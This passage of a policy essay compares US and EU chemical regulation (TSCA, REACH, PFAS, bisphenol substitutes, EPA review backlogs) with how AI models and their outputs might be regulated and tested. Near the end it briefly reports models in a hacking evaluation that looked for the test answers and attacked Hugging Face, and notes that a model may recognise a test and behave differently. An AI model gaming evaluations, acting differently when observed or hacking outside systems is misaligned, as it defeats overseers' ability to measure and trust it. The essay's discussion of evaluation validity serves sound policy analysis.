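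Progress on existing chemicals has been faster since 2016 but is still slow. EPA had completed rules for ten of them by early 2026, according to Marrapese and colleagues. Five went through the full process, and five took a quicker route for toxic substances that persist in the environment and build up in living things. All five full-process rules faced court challenges. The amendment made tests easier to order, but EPA issued no test orders between October 2024 and the end of June 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026).

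### The methylene chloride ruling

*East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, the case about the paint-stripping solvent methylene chloride, tested how far the amendment had lightened EPA's burden. In its 2020 evaluation, EPA found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of the 53 uses of the solvent it identified (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*). The 2024 rule banned 40 uses and let 13 continue under strict workplace controls, including an eight-hour average exposure limit of 2 parts per million, compared with OSHA's limit of 25.

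In September 2026 the Fifth Circuit, which had also rejected the asbestos ban, threw out the rule and the risk finding behind it. The court rejected a separate challenge from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that wanted stricter regulation. According to *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026), the court held that EPA had to judge each use separately instead of judging the chemical as a whole. It also found that EPA had not shown why it needed limits so far below OSHA's, since the Act allows restrictions only "to the extent necessary" to remove an unreasonable risk.

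The court also found no substantial evidence for EPA's assumption that workers don't use masks, gloves or other protective equipment. This assumption makes a large difference to the estimated risk. It overstates the risk in a well-run factory, but assuming that everyone wears a mask would miss the workers who don't. Evidence of what workers actually wear would settle the question, and under this ruling EPA has to find it.

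EPA had stopped defending part of its own rule, so the case was an imperfect test of what a determined regulator could prove. In May 2025, under a new administration, the agency told the court that it would no longer support two of its earlier positions (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent*, 2025). The judges questioned the abandoned policies at the hearing anyway (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Mull Impact of EPA’s Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule*, 2025). The court's reading of the Act will still affect later rules. Bergeson expects EPA to need a strong written record for its decisions and a robust justification whenever it sets aside evidence in that record.

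The bans and exposure limits in the 2024 rule no longer apply, and EPA has to make its case again.

Weak evidence can also count against an agency that decides not to regulate. In May 2026 another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, sent back EPA's rule on the flame retardant decaBDE. According to Beveridge & Diamond, the court found that EPA lacked substantial evidence for leaving some sources of exposure alone, including waste water and recyclable goods. Congress had ordered EPA to restrict that class of persistent chemicals, so the agency had to justify its inaction. EPA lost both cases because it had too little evidence, but the default in the statute determined whether industry or its opponents benefited.

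If a law on AI models required the regulator to prove an unreasonable risk in each use before restricting a model, restrictions would be very difficult to impose. EPA took about four years to evaluate 53 uses of one solvent. Nobody could list all the uses of a general-purpose model, so the regulator would never finish. A single molecule or program usually has fewer uses, so the same requirement would be difficult but possible to meet.

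### What REACH asks of companies

REACH puts more of the work on companies. They pay for the tests, and under the "no data, no market" rule, missing data are a problem for them, at least until they have registered.

Adelman agrees that this corrects the most significant perceived defect in TSCA, but argues that for most chemicals the change is more rhetorical than substantive. The law demands little of companies that make small amounts, lets them replace standard tests with other methods, and gives officials discretion over how strictly to apply it. Adelman wrote in 2010, before most registration deadlines had passed, so this was a forecast. Part of it follows from the law's design, because a duty to file data puts the burden on the company only if someone checks the data.

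Cost explains much of that design. Adelman cites an estimate that the world spent about €2 billion a year on toxicity testing at the end of the 2000s. A study costs about the same whether the company makes one tonne or a thousand. Spread over one year's output, a €100,000 study would add ten cents per kilogram for a company making 1,000 tonnes and €100 per kilogram for a company making one tonne. The smaller company might well drop the product. REACH therefore reserves the longer animal studies for larger quantities, which also limits the number of animals used. American regulators are trying to reduce animal tests by other means. In June 2026 EPA added 13 methods to its list of alternatives that need no new tests on vertebrates.

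Medicines are the best example of putting the full burden of proving safety on the company. Adelman describes drug regulation as the most stringent system for any chemical, and cites an average cost of nearly $400 million to test a drug in 2008. The US Food and Drug Administration approved just 19 new medicines in 2007. A successful medicine can earn back its testing costs, but a product like a new floor polish can't, so a government that applied the same standard to every industrial chemical would get very few new ones, including safer replacements for those already in use.

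The opposite approach is to let a product onto the market and watch what happens. This saves testing costs and time, but regulators learn about any harm from the people who suffer it. REACH and TSCA fall between these extremes.

### EPA's record with new chemicals

EPA's workload increased about fivefold because the 2016 amendment required it to make a finding on every new-chemical notice, according to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. Before the amendment, EPA made findings on about 20% of submissions and dropped the other 80% from further review, which allowed those chemicals onto the market.

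Each review has 13 steps. After checking that the notice is complete, staff examine the substance's chemistry, how it would move and break down in the environment, what harm it could do to people and wildlife, and how much of it workers might encounter. Where test results are missing, staff use predictive models. Between June 2016 and 1 April 2025, EPA completed work on 2,267 notices, covering new chemicals, significant new uses and commercial microbes.

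| Outcome | Notices | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company may sell without restrictions | 777 | 34% |
| Company may sell with restrictions, in some cases while it develops more information | 1,001 | 44% |
| Company may not sell, either at all or until it supplies more information | 23 | 1% |
| Company withdrew the notice | 466 | 21% |

Outright refusal is even rarer than the table suggests. EPA issued ten of the 23 refusals in fiscal year 2024, and the Fifth Circuit struck down nine of those ten in March 2024. They concerned Inhance, a company whose fluorination process created some long-lasting fluorinated chemicals by accident. EPA treated this as a significant new use, and Inhance replied that it had been using the process for decades, as Beveridge & Diamond's *What's New?* explains.

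The withdrawals are harder to interpret. Marrapese and colleagues attribute them to EPA, and some companies probably did give up because they expected a refusal or an expensive order. Others may have lost a customer or grown tired of waiting. The figures don't separate these cases, so the share of chemicals that EPA's review kept off the market could be from 1% to just over 20%.

The same law has also produced very different results from year to year. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2019, EPA cleared 267 of 402 completed notices without restrictions, or 66%. In 2023 it cleared 20 of 145, or 14%. In the first half of 2026 it made only 13 findings that a substance was unlikely to present an unreasonable risk, and all its other completed reviews ended with a finding that the substance might present one. The Act doesn't specify how much reassurance is enough, and officials have evidently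 disagreed about that.

More than half of the applications EPA receives each year ask for an exemption from the full process. The most common type is the low-volume exemption, for a company that will make no more than 10,000 kilograms of a substance a year. EPA still assesses the risk, but is supposed to decide within 30 days. From June 2016 to April 2025 it completed 2,499 exemption requests of all types, granting 1,966 and denying 358. A low-volume exemption applies only to the company that asked for it, and some persistent chemicals don't qualify.

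Many AI-designed molecules would probably reach the market through low-volume exemptions, at least at first. These exemptions are popular for specialised materials in computer chips and batteries, according to *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), in which the American Chemistry Council, an industry association, argues for faster reviews. A company that made eight tonnes of such a material could apply for an exemption in the United States but would have to file a registration dossier in the EU. The American exemption requires less paperwork but includes a government risk assessment, which EU registration does not.

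### Why the reviews run late

EPA typically met the 90-day limit less than 10% of the time in reviews it completed from 2017 to 2022, according to *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. On 1 June 2026, 571 submissions, including exemption requests, were pending, down from 584 in January. The American Chemistry Council counted 453 full notices under review on 28 May, of which 416 were past the 90-day limit and 307 had waited more than a year.

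Chemical companies mostly blame EPA for delays in reviewing new chemicals. GAO interviewed 19 manufacturers for *New Chemicals Program* (2025), and 16 reported delays. They blamed too few staff and reviewers without enough expertise, among other things. Nine complained that the requirements were unclear. One said that EPA wouldn't reveal which similar chemicals it had used to estimate the risk, so the company couldn't check the reasoning. GAO warned that its small sample did not represent the whole industry. The American Chemistry Council argues that the delays leave factories idle and push research abroad, and that the programme's structure and funding were never suited to its present workload.

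EPA says its main problem is a lack of resources, including staff. GAO found that poor planning had made the shortage worse. EPA had assessed its skills gaps in 2021, but officials admitted that the assessment was out of date, and the agency had no long-term strategy for recruiting and keeping scientists. It drew up a plan in 2024, then paused it after a reorganisation in October 2025.

The reviews also take more work than they used to. EPA prepares several technical reports for each chemical, and often has to negotiate an order with the company and then write a significant new use rule. Marrapese and colleagues, who are industry lawyers, accept that the greater openness required since 2016 makes the 90-day limit hard to meet.

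Companies cause some of the delay. On 1 April 2025, 136 of the 427 notices under review were waiting for the company, either to give EPA more information (55) or to sign an order (81). In the previous six months, EPA had finished 178 initial risk assessments and done further work on 80 that it had already completed once, for example because a company had sent new information. A law that required test results at the start would probably avoid some of this extra work but make applications more expensive.

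The industry's complaint about staffing largely matches EPA's complaint about resources, since Congress multiplied the work without extending the deadline. EPA has had similar trouble with existing chemicals. After the initial planning stage, it missed all but one of the deadlines for the first ten chemicals. By the end of June 2026, it had completed one of the eleven evaluations that a court settlement required that year.

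Delays in reviewing a new chemical now hurt its manufacturer and protect chemicals already on sale. Six of the 19 manufacturers told GAO that slow reviews gave existing chemicals a competitive advantage. If a new solvent is less toxic than the one it would replace, the delay also harms the public. Any law that requires proof only for new products carries this risk, including an AI rule that held up a safer new model while older ones stayed in use.

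Companies may have responded by proposing fewer chemicals. EPA received 450 notices in the 2017 fiscal year and 192 in 2024. The American Chemistry Council attributes the earlier part of the decline to uncertainty about the amended law. Higher fees may also have discouraged some companies. The figures don't measure how many of the chemicals that companies didn't propose would have been safe.

The draft bills of 2026 proposed several ways to shorten the queue. The House text would have required EPA to review similar chemicals together and explain why any review ran late. The Senate text would have let accredited outside assessors do some of the work and created a lighter procedure for certain substances made in quantities below 500 kilograms a year. Outside assessors would add capacity, but the public could rely on them only if they were independent of the companies whose chemicals they reviewed.

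### How many AI outputs a regulator could review

AI could lengthen the queue, but by less than the number of designs suggests. Suppose AI systems design a million molecules in a year and companies put one in 10,000 into commercial production. EPA would receive 100 extra notices, adding a fifth to the roughly 500 submissions it has received annually in recent years. The strain would be greater if every molecule needed a full review, because only 192 of the submissions in the 2024 fiscal year were full notices. The estimate also depends heavily on the share that goes into production. If companies produced one in 1,000, EPA would receive 1,000 extra notices, and its total would triple.

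The need to manufacture a chemical limits how many new ones a regulator must review. A company needs a plant, raw materials and customers before a new molecule is worth filing a notice about, so the regulator doesn't have to review designs that nobody makes. However, this kind of review would also miss a poison that someone made privately.

No such filter applies to images. Reviewing a billion images at one minute each would take 16.7 million hours, so a regulator would need about 8,300 full-time reviewers, each working 2,000 hours a year, to finish within a year. A minute might be enough to see that a picture shows a naked woman, but not to find out whether she is a real person or agreed to the picture.

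Software could do the first check. If a filter flagged 1% of the images, people would have to look at ten million of them. That would take about 83 person-years, which an agency could manage. But any harmful image the filter missed would go out without human review. EPA made a similar tradeoff with new chemicals before 2016.

Programs take far longer than a minute to review, and their makers keep changing them. If a company updated an app every week and each version needed a 90-day review, it would have written about a dozen newer versions before the first was approved. A regulator could reasonably demand proof of safety for the software in a dialysis machine, where a fault may kill someone and the hospital can wait for an update. The same demand would halt ordinary software development and delay security fixes.

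Advanced AI models are few by comparison. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten US companies build them. If ten companies each released five models a year, a regulator would have 50 to examine, about a ninth of the number of submissions EPA received in fiscal year 2024. The labour needed to glance at a billion images would be enough to give each model a team of more than 160 people for a year. But each model would need far more work than a solvent because it can do so many different things, and a regulator would have to compete with AI companies for people who could test it.

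Proof of safety before release is therefore realistic for molecules that companies want to manufacture and for some safety-critical software, but not for everyday programs or for images, audio and video. Tests on the model can partly make up for the missing review by measuring how often it produces something harmful and whether users can get around its safeguards, but they can't show that any particular output is safe. A model that produced one harmful image in 10,000 might look safe in testing, yet it would produce 100,000 harmful images among a billion, and other rules would have to cover those after they appeared.

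Model tests cannot replace chemical tests either. A model might propose harmless solvents for years and then propose one that damages the liver, and only tests on that solvent would reveal the harm. A government could still use model tests to decide which outputs to examine more closely, much as EPA uses data on similar chemicals.

A law on model testing would also have to assign the burden of proof. If a regulator could demand tests only after showing that a model might be dangerous, it would be in the same position as EPA under the 1976 Act, because the developer would hold most of the evidence. The law could avoid this by requiring a standard set of tests for every model it covers. It would also have to specify what happens when the regulator misses its deadline. If developers could then go ahead, an understaffed agency would let most models through unexamined. If they had to wait, as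 chemical companies do now, a model could be obsolete before the regulator approved it.

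## Missing and poor safety data

Unlike TSCA, REACH makes companies file a standard set of data before anyone has shown a risk. This doesn't guarantee usable data, because a company can submit a dossier on time and still leave out a study or rely on one that tested a different substance. German government scientists and ECHA each examined REACH dossiers closely and found data gaps in many of them.

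### What companies can file instead of a test

REACH requires companies to avoid tests on vertebrates wherever possible, so it lets them fill parts of a dossier in other ways. A company can waive a test if it gives a reason, for example that the test is technically impossible or that people will hardly come into contact with the substance. It can use test data from one substance to predict the properties of a similar one (read-across). It can also combine several weaker pieces of evidence (weight of evidence) or use a computer model that estimates toxicity from a molecule's structure.

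Read-across reduces animal testing and saves money, and it often works because similar molecules tend to behave alike in the body. Some similar molecules have very different effects, though. People drink ethanol, but a small glass of methanol, which has one fewer carbon atom, can blind or kill. ECHA therefore wants companies to explain why two substances should behave alike and to set out their known properties side by side. It also warned in *Evaluation under REACH*, its progress report for 2013, that a number from an unspecified computer model would not be acceptable.

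### The German studies

Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, and its Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) began a joint project on REACH dossiers in 2014. They first screened 1,814 dossiers for chemicals in the highest tonnage band (at least 1,000 tonnes a year) against seven requirements, such as data on whether the chemical breaks down in the environment and whether it affects reproduction. According to the Umweltbundesamt's *Chemicals Regulation REACH*, 58% of the dossiers failed at least one requirement and 27% failed two or more.

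Of the other 42%, only one dossier, out of 1,814 screened in total, met every requirement. The agencies labelled the rest "complex", mostly because the company had offered a waiver or data on another substance, which the screening could not assess. The 58% is therefore the share in which the screening found a failure, and the agencies didn't yet know how many of the complex dossiers met the requirements.

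Oertel, Maul and colleagues (2017), in *REACH Compliance*, re-examined the waivers and substitute data. Depending on the property, between 12% and 61% of the entries lacked essential information or needed correction, and between 19% and 56% were acceptable. The researchers couldn't reach a conclusion on the rest, often because a study had followed no standard method and would have taken too long to assess. BfR (2018) put the average failure rate for this tonnage band at 32%.

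The team also checked whether companies had tested the substance they registered. In a random sample of dossiers, the test material matched in 66% of the main studies, didn't match in 28%, and was unclear in 6%. Some companies may have intended to use read-across without saying so. Joint filing causes a related problem, because companies can share test results only if they all make the same substance. For substances with several main constituents, only half of the groups met this condition for every member.

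The last part of the project covered the band from 100 to 1,000 tonnes. *REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Menz and colleagues, 2020) screened 2,053 dossiers, then examined eight properties more closely in 500 chosen at random. Only 12% of the screened entries contained an accepted standard test on the registered substance itself, while 57% relied on a waiver or substitute data. The table gives average results for the 500 dossiers.

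| Evidence examined | Acceptable | Not acceptable | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All entries | 45% | 24% | 31% |
| Read-across | 61% | 17% | 21% |
| Weight of evidence | 28% | 24% | 48% |

The 24% in the first row is a share of entries, and each dossier had eight entries, one for each property. The share of dossiers with at least one failure was higher, at least 46%, because that many failed on toxicity to wildlife alone. For reproductive toxicity, the researchers left 76% of the entries undecided.

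A read-across counted as "acceptable" if it had a suitable justification and a proper study of the similar substance. The researchers did not assess whether the predictions were scientifically correct, so some of the 61% might fail a stricter review, while some of the undecided entries might pass.

### The industry's reply

The German chemical industry association, VCI, called the criticism in the first study largely unjustified (VCI 2015). Companies had prepared their dossiers for the 2010 deadline, while ECHA was still writing much of its guidance, but the agencies judged the dossiers by the guidance in force in March 2014. The filing software had changed too, so some fields that looked empty hadn't existed when the companies filled in the forms. The screening was partly automated and could miss information elsewhere in the dossier.

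VCI's best point was that a dossier using alternatives to animal tests could not score "compliant" in the screening, even though REACH requires companies to use such alternatives where they can. The agencies had also acknowledged that they didn't separate formal mistakes from real gaps in the science, and that some older studies they rejected might have proved adequate on closer reading.

These objections make the first study a poor guide to how many companies broke the law. They apply less to the later work, which did examine the alternatives and accepted most of the read-across in the middle band. That band also included dossiers filed as late as March 2017, after companies had had years of guidance. About a quarter of the entries still failed. A chemical with a faulty dossier may be safe, but a regulator can't tell from the dossier.

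VCI agreed that authorities should punish companies that deliberately file incomplete dossiers, and pointed out that German law already allowed up to two years in prison for doing so. It considered existing powers sufficient. The Umweltbundesamt's president, Maria Krautzberger, wanted ECHA to have more resources and to stop accepting incomplete registrations.

### ECHA's own checks

REACH originally required ECHA to check 5% of dossiers, and the target rose to 20% in 2019, according to JD Supra. In 2025 ECHA carried out 214 checks covering almost 1,200 registrations, since one check can cover many companies that share the same data. It also adopted 208 decisions ordering companies to supply more information.

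Many of the 208 decisions came from earlier checks, so the share of dossiers that failed is not 208 out of 214, or 97%. When ECHA finds a gap, it sends the company a draft decision and allows 30 days for comments, and national authorities can then propose changes before ECHA adopts a final decision. In 2013, ECHA completed 928 checks and found problems in 566 of them, or 61%, but adopted only 159 final decisions. Dividing decisions by checks would have given a failure rate of 17%.

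ECHA's failure rates are also a poor guide to the average dossier, because ECHA makes sensible use of its limited staff by using software to search for dossiers that probably have gaps. If 2,000 out of 10,000 dossiers were faulty, and the software picked out 500 of which 400 were faulty, the failure rate among the checked dossiers would be 80%, although the true rate was 20%. From 2008 to 2017, ECHA found faults in 69% of the dossiers it checked in the highest tonnage band and 77% in the next. ECHA's *Evaluation under REACH*, the report for 2017, attributes these high rates to the search for suspected gaps.

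Random selection avoids this. By the end of 2013, ECHA had checked 175 dossiers picked at random, and 122 of them, or 70%, needed correction. The rate for all 1,348 checked dossiers was 66%, even though many of those were picked because ECHA suspected problems. The rate was probably higher for the random dossiers because ECHA checked them thoroughly, while many targeted checks covered only a few properties.

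The random sample of 175 dossiers has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. It therefore suggests that the German agencies were right about widespread gaps in early dossiers, even if their screening was crude. It can't establish how common such gaps are today, and ECHA warned against using its check results to judge the whole database.

Companies often fix the gaps once ECHA orders them to. In 2025 the agency found about 70% of their responses sufficient. In 2017 it found that 85% of the data requirements it followed up had been met, but that figure included tests the companies had proposed themselves, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Even a sufficient response may arrive years after the substance went on sale.

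Other dossiers go out of date. Bjorn Hansen, then ECHA's executive director, wrote in the 2017 report that companies had not updated a large part of the dossiers since first submitting them. ECHA's *Five years on* (2026) reports that dossiers improved between 2021 and 2025 but that many substances still await full evaluation. Over that period, ECHA requested 6,693 pieces of information in 1,198 decisions, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations*. SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) notes that data quality and late updates remain problems.

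In Britain, a chemical can be registered with little safety data. After leaving the EU, Britain set up its own version of REACH and gave companies with existing registrations extra time to submit the data. *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)*, by the British safety regulator HSE, reports that most dossiers submitted by the end of 2025 contained little data. HSE concentrated on substances new to the system and completed 13 checks, six of which led to draft requests for more data.

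### Harm that appears late

A complete dossier can also miss harm that takes years to develop. A 90-day animal study may detect early liver damage, but it won't show what happens to people who drink small amounts of a chemical for thirty years.

PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances), often called forever chemicals, are more than 12,000 compounds that resist heat, water and grease. Companies have used them since the 1940s in products such as non-stick pans, food packaging and firefighting foam. They break down extremely slowly, and some accumulate in the body. Legal Planet's *Everywhere and Forever All at Once* (2024) points out that they were among the existing chemicals that TSCA left on the market.

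DuPont used one of them, PFOA (also known as C8), to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. Researchers publicly established its harm to people only in 2011, when a science panel began to report links with illnesses including kidney and testicular cancer. A lawsuit by residents against DuPont had led to the panel, and the settlement paid for the research. By then the chemical was in almost everyone's blood. More than 90% of pregnant women in the United States still have some exposure to PFOA and a related compound, years after manufacturers phased them out.

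### Evidence that companies kept to themselves

Part of the delay came from slow science, and part from companies not publishing their findings. *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) compares 39 internal documents from DuPont and 3M, dated 1961 to 2006, with the published research. In 1961 DuPont's chief toxicologist reported that low doses of Teflon materials enlarged rats' livers. By 1970 the company's laboratory had found C8 to be "highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when ingested". In a 1979 study, two dogs died after a single dose of a compound closely related to C8.

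There was less evidence about people, but it was alarming. A DuPont survey around 1980 covered eight pregnancies among workers, and two of the babies had eye defects. Eight pregnancies are too few to establish a cause, but the result was a good reason to investigate further. DuPont moved women away from C8 and told employees in 1981 that it knew of no evidence that the chemical had caused birth defects at the company.

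How DuPont defined a normal test result also affected what it reported. Its doctor had found raised liver enzymes in exposed workers at nearly four times the rate in a comparison group. The company sent the samples to two laboratories that defined the normal range differently, adopted the more permissive range, and reported no conclusive evidence of a health problem.

The documents come from a lawyer who sued DuPont, so they are a small and selective collection. Outsiders also had some information. In 1980 a 3M doctor published data on fluorochemicals in workers' blood, and several animal studies that decade reported liver damage. But 3M had detected PFAS in fish in the 1970s, and *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time* calls it remarkable how little the companies did to study such warnings in depth.

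### The duty to report substantial risks

Section 8(e) of TSCA requires companies that make, import, process or distribute a chemical to give EPA any information indicating that the chemical may pose a substantial risk to health or the environment. In 2004 EPA accused DuPont of breaking this rule over PFOA. The company settled the following year without admitting liability, agreeing to a $10.25 million penalty and $6.25 million of environmental projects. Seven of the eight counts concerned unreported risk information, some of which DuPont had held since 1981, according to EPA (2005).

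EPA called the settlement the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained. CBS News reported at the time that the fine could have been more than $300 million, and Gaber and her co-authors calculate that the settlement cost less than 2% of a year's revenue from PFOA. A company that expected such a small penalty, more than twenty years late, would have little financial reason to report.

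Paying for the missing research later didn't easily produce it either. As part of the settlement, DuPont agreed to spend $5 million testing whether nine of its products broke down into PFOA. The tests were supposed to take three years but were harder than expected. According to EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements*, after repeated attempts, the remaining $1.5 million was spent on research instruments for two universities.

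When companies do report safety information, regulators still have to read it. In October 2025, EPA (2025) announced that it had cleared a backlog of more than 3,000 substantial-risk reports. Staff marked 920 of them, almost a third, as high interest and sent them to colleagues across the agency. Reports that contained no trade secrets had already gone onto a public website automatically, but EPA had not sorted them for the officials who might need them. EPA did not say in the announcement whether any of the reports led to new restrictions.

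### What counts as a safety test for an AI output

An AI-designed molecule can go through the same tests as any other molecule. Toxicologists have agreed on standard methods, so a regulator can compare 90-day studies from different laboratories. The gaps in REACH dossiers arise mostly because companies don't run these tests or don't properly justify the alternatives.

Testing a program is less straightforward. A tester can run it on sample data, look for known types of security flaw and try to break into it. But a script that deletes old files may do no harm on the tester's computer and still be disastrous on a hospital's server. The program may also change after the test, which leaves the developer with the same problem as a chemical company whose study used the wrong material. Repeating every test after every change would be wasteful, so a law might allow a form of read-across, in which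 developers use one version's test results for another. The developer would have to show why the change couldn't affect safety. Showing that the change was small wouldn't be enough, since changing one line can open a security hole.

Images have no equivalent of a toxicity test, because the harm often depends on facts that are not in the file, such as whether the subject consented. A law requiring safety data for every image before publication would produce a lot of paperwork but little useful evidence. A duty to obtain the subject's consent would make more sense, because an investigator could ask for proof after a complaint.

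### When nobody can tell that AI made something

An output rule still applies when nobody can tell that AI was involved, but it is hard to learn which outputs cause harm. Scientists could study PFOA because it stays in the blood long enough to measure, but no comparable test measures how much AI-written advice someone has followed.

Suppose a popular AI model puts the same security flaw in one of every 500 programs it writes. Each company that suffers a break-in sees only its own program. An investigator who doesn't know that one model wrote the programs may treat the break-ins as unrelated, and the flaw will keep appearing in new software. Labels could show that the programs came from the same model, if they survived copying and editing. After several similar failures, an investigator could also compare records kept by the companies that use AI.

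Small harms spread over many people are even harder to detect. The 2026 essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* gives the example of a hiring system that consistently ranks certain candidates a little lower. A rejected applicant cannot notice this because the pattern appears only across thousands of decisions. The employer or developer holds that evidence, much as DuPont held its workers' medical results. A rule on the use of AI would work better here than an output rule because it could require employers to examine the rankings as a whole.

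### Developers' reports on their own models

When AI developers release a new model, they often publish a report on how they tested it and what they found. These reports share some weaknesses with REACH dossiers. The company selects the tests, usually runs many of them itself and decides how to present the results. Readers can't see tests that the company ran but left out. The essay warns that evidence gathered inside AI companies may stay private for years, as evidence about PFAS did.

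The essay also argues that when a developer declares a model fit for release, outsiders often can't tell how much that conclusion depended on the choice of test. DuPont's two definitions of a normal liver result are a simple example. A developer could similarly set the pass mark for a dangerous ability after seeing the model's score. Publishing the pass mark before the test would prevent that.

A deeper problem is validity, or whether a test measures what people think it measures. If a model refuses 1,000 requests for help with a poison, it may be safe, or it may refuse only requests worded like the ones in its training. A low score on a hacking test may mean that the model can't hack, or that the testers gave it poor tools. A high score can also mislead, since the models that looked for the answers to OpenAI's hacking test could have scored well without solving the problems. Their attack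 on Hugging Face, however, was good evidence that they could hack.

Toxicologists have also disputed the validity of their tests, which use rats to predict effects in people and give them much larger doses than people receive. According to the essay, by the early 1980s US agencies were producing very different risk estimates from the same studies because they made different assumptions about low doses. A 1983 report from the National Research Council, known as the Red Book, recommended separating the question of how large a risk is from the question of how much risk society should accept. It also divided the first question into steps, so that people could at least identify the assumption they disagreed about.

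The essay proposes that AI developers and regulators make the same separation. A developer would report what its tests found, including the uncertainties, and separately explain why it considered the remaining risk acceptable. This would take little effort and make it harder to present a commercial decision as a scientific result. It wouldn't make an invalid test valid, and the Red Book didn't end the arguments about low doses.

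AI testing is also harder than toxicology in some ways. An AI model may recognise a test and behave differently, whereas a rat's liver responds to a chemical in the same way whether or not it is observed. The essay concedes that the number of chemicals is reasonably finite, while AI models keep multiplying and a minor change to a model can alter its safety. A developer relying on an older model's results would therefore need to repeat at least some of the tests on the new one.

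ECHA could check only a fraction of its dossiers, but if developers released about 50 advanced models a year, as in the earlier estimate, an AI regulator could examine every report and repeat the most important tests itself. It would have to keep some of its test questions secret, because developers could train their models on published ones. It would also need enough staff to read the incident reports that some AI laws now require, or they could pile up as the substantial-risk reports did at EPA.

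## Replacing a restricted product with a similar one

When a regulator restricts a chemical, the companies that used it need a substitute, and they often choose a similar one. This is called regrettable substitution if the replacement proves as harmful or if nobody has tested it properly. The term first appeared in the scientific literature in 2011, according to *Grouping strategies for assessing and managing persistent and mobile substances*, but the practice is older.

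### Why companies choose a close relative

Molecules with similar structures often do the same job in a product. A manufacturer can usually swap one for another without rebuilding its factory, changing its process or repeating its product tests. But similar molecules are also likely to have similar toxic effects.

Escher (2026), in *The Dose Makes the Poison*, complains that slightly altered chemicals are "initially presumed innocent" even when they resemble a known hazard. REACH also requires less data on replacements made in small quantities, as Dosunmu, Whiting and colleagues (2026) point out in *Preventing regrettable substitution through regulatory frameworks*. *Modernizing persistence–bioaccumulation–toxicity (PBT) assessment with high throughput animal-free methods* warns that many replacements can divide up the market of one banned chemical while each stays below the one-tonne threshold.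 If sixty companies each made 900 kilograms a year of a different replacement, they would produce 54 tonnes a year without filing a dossier.

A replacement may also do a different kind of harm. In the late 1990s, companies increasingly used the solvent 1-bromopropane in place of methylene chloride and another solvent linked to cancer. Reports of severe nerve damage among workers followed within months, according to *Alternatives Assessment Frameworks*. A company that compared the solvents only on cancer risk would have missed the risk of nerve damage.

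A very different chemical isn't always a safer replacement. Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons in the 1920s to replace refrigerants that were toxic, corrosive or flammable. The new chemicals avoided those hazards but damaged the ozone layer, a harm that no toxicity test would have revealed.

### Bisphenol A

Bisphenol A (BPA) is used to make hard plastics and the resins that line food cans, and to develop the colour on printed till receipts. It activates the cell receptor for the hormone oestrogen. The European Food Safety Authority has cut its tolerable daily intake for BPA 20,000-fold, to 0.2 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight. The EU banned BPA in materials that touch food in December 2024, and Switzerland followed in July 2025, according to Food Packaging Forum's *Alternatives to BPA are mostly not safer, scientists find*.

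Manufacturers had already turned to similar molecules, mainly bisphenol S and bisphenol F. Their sales grew substantially, although scientists knew much less about their hazards. The EU has since classified bisphenol S as toxic to reproduction.

*Beyond Estrogenicity* (Srebny, Henneberger and colleagues, 2025) compared BPA with 26 alternatives in six laboratory tests on cells, for effects on hormone receptors, on the growth of nerve cells and on mitochondria, which supply a cell with energy. The researchers compared potency by measuring how much of each chemical was needed to produce a small, fixed response.

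Nineteen of the alternatives activated the oestrogen receptor, and five did so at lower concentrations than BPA. The most potent, which differs from BPA only by a small extra group of atoms, was 26 times as strong as BPA. Small changes near the middle of the molecule evidently did little to remove the effect. Bulkier additions to its two rings often removed it, probably because the altered molecule no longer fitted the receptor.

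Six of the seven BPA alternatives that did not affect the oestrogen receptor activated a different receptor, PPARγ, which scientists have linked to weight gain. BPA had no effect on PPARγ. A company that tested its new product only for the best-known problem with BPA, its effect on the oestrogen receptor, could therefore have declared the product safe.

The best candidate was TMCD, a small ring-shaped molecule that isn't a bisphenol. It showed no specific activity in any of the tests. TMCD can replace BPA in some plastics, though not as a direct substitute, and it doesn't work in till receipts. Every alternative that works in receipts had a specific effect in at least one test. Plastics made with TMCD also contain other ingredients, so the finished product might still be harmful.

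These tests were done on cells, and the exact ranking is uncertain. Some of a chemical sticks to proteins in the liquid around the cells and never reaches them. Henneberger, Bardehly and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in *In Vitro Exposure Assessment Improves Hazard Ranking of Bisphenol A Alternatives*. The estimated potency of one alternative, tetrachlorobisphenol A, rose from about a ninth of BPA's to almost 13 times BPA's. The correction made several water-repelling alternatives look worse, which strengthens the case against treating them as safe.

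*Replacement bisphenols, phthalates, and micro-/nanoplastic exposures in human reproductive endocrinology* finds that the effects of replacement bisphenols vary with the molecule, the dose and the test, and that the evidence doesn't support a general claim that they are safe or that they are more dangerous than BPA.

### PFOA and GenX

Companies replaced the best-known PFAS before any law required it. In 2000, under pressure from EPA, 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS, a PFAS used in stain-resistant coatings and firefighting foam. Other manufacturers took over the market because no law stopped them, according to *The unintentional role of chemical regulation in regrettable substitution* by Dosunmu, Whiting and colleagues.

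Between 2006 and 2015, eight companies phased out PFOA in the United States under a voluntary agreement with EPA. They did so partly by switching to other PFAS, including GenX, which replaced PFOA in making non-stick plastics. EPA declared the programme a success. But the agreement didn't bind companies outside it, and there was little safety data on the replacements.

Many of the replacements for PFOA and PFOS are less toxic and build up less in the body. But they still persist in the environment, and manufacturers often need more of them to get the same performance, which can offset the lower toxicity.

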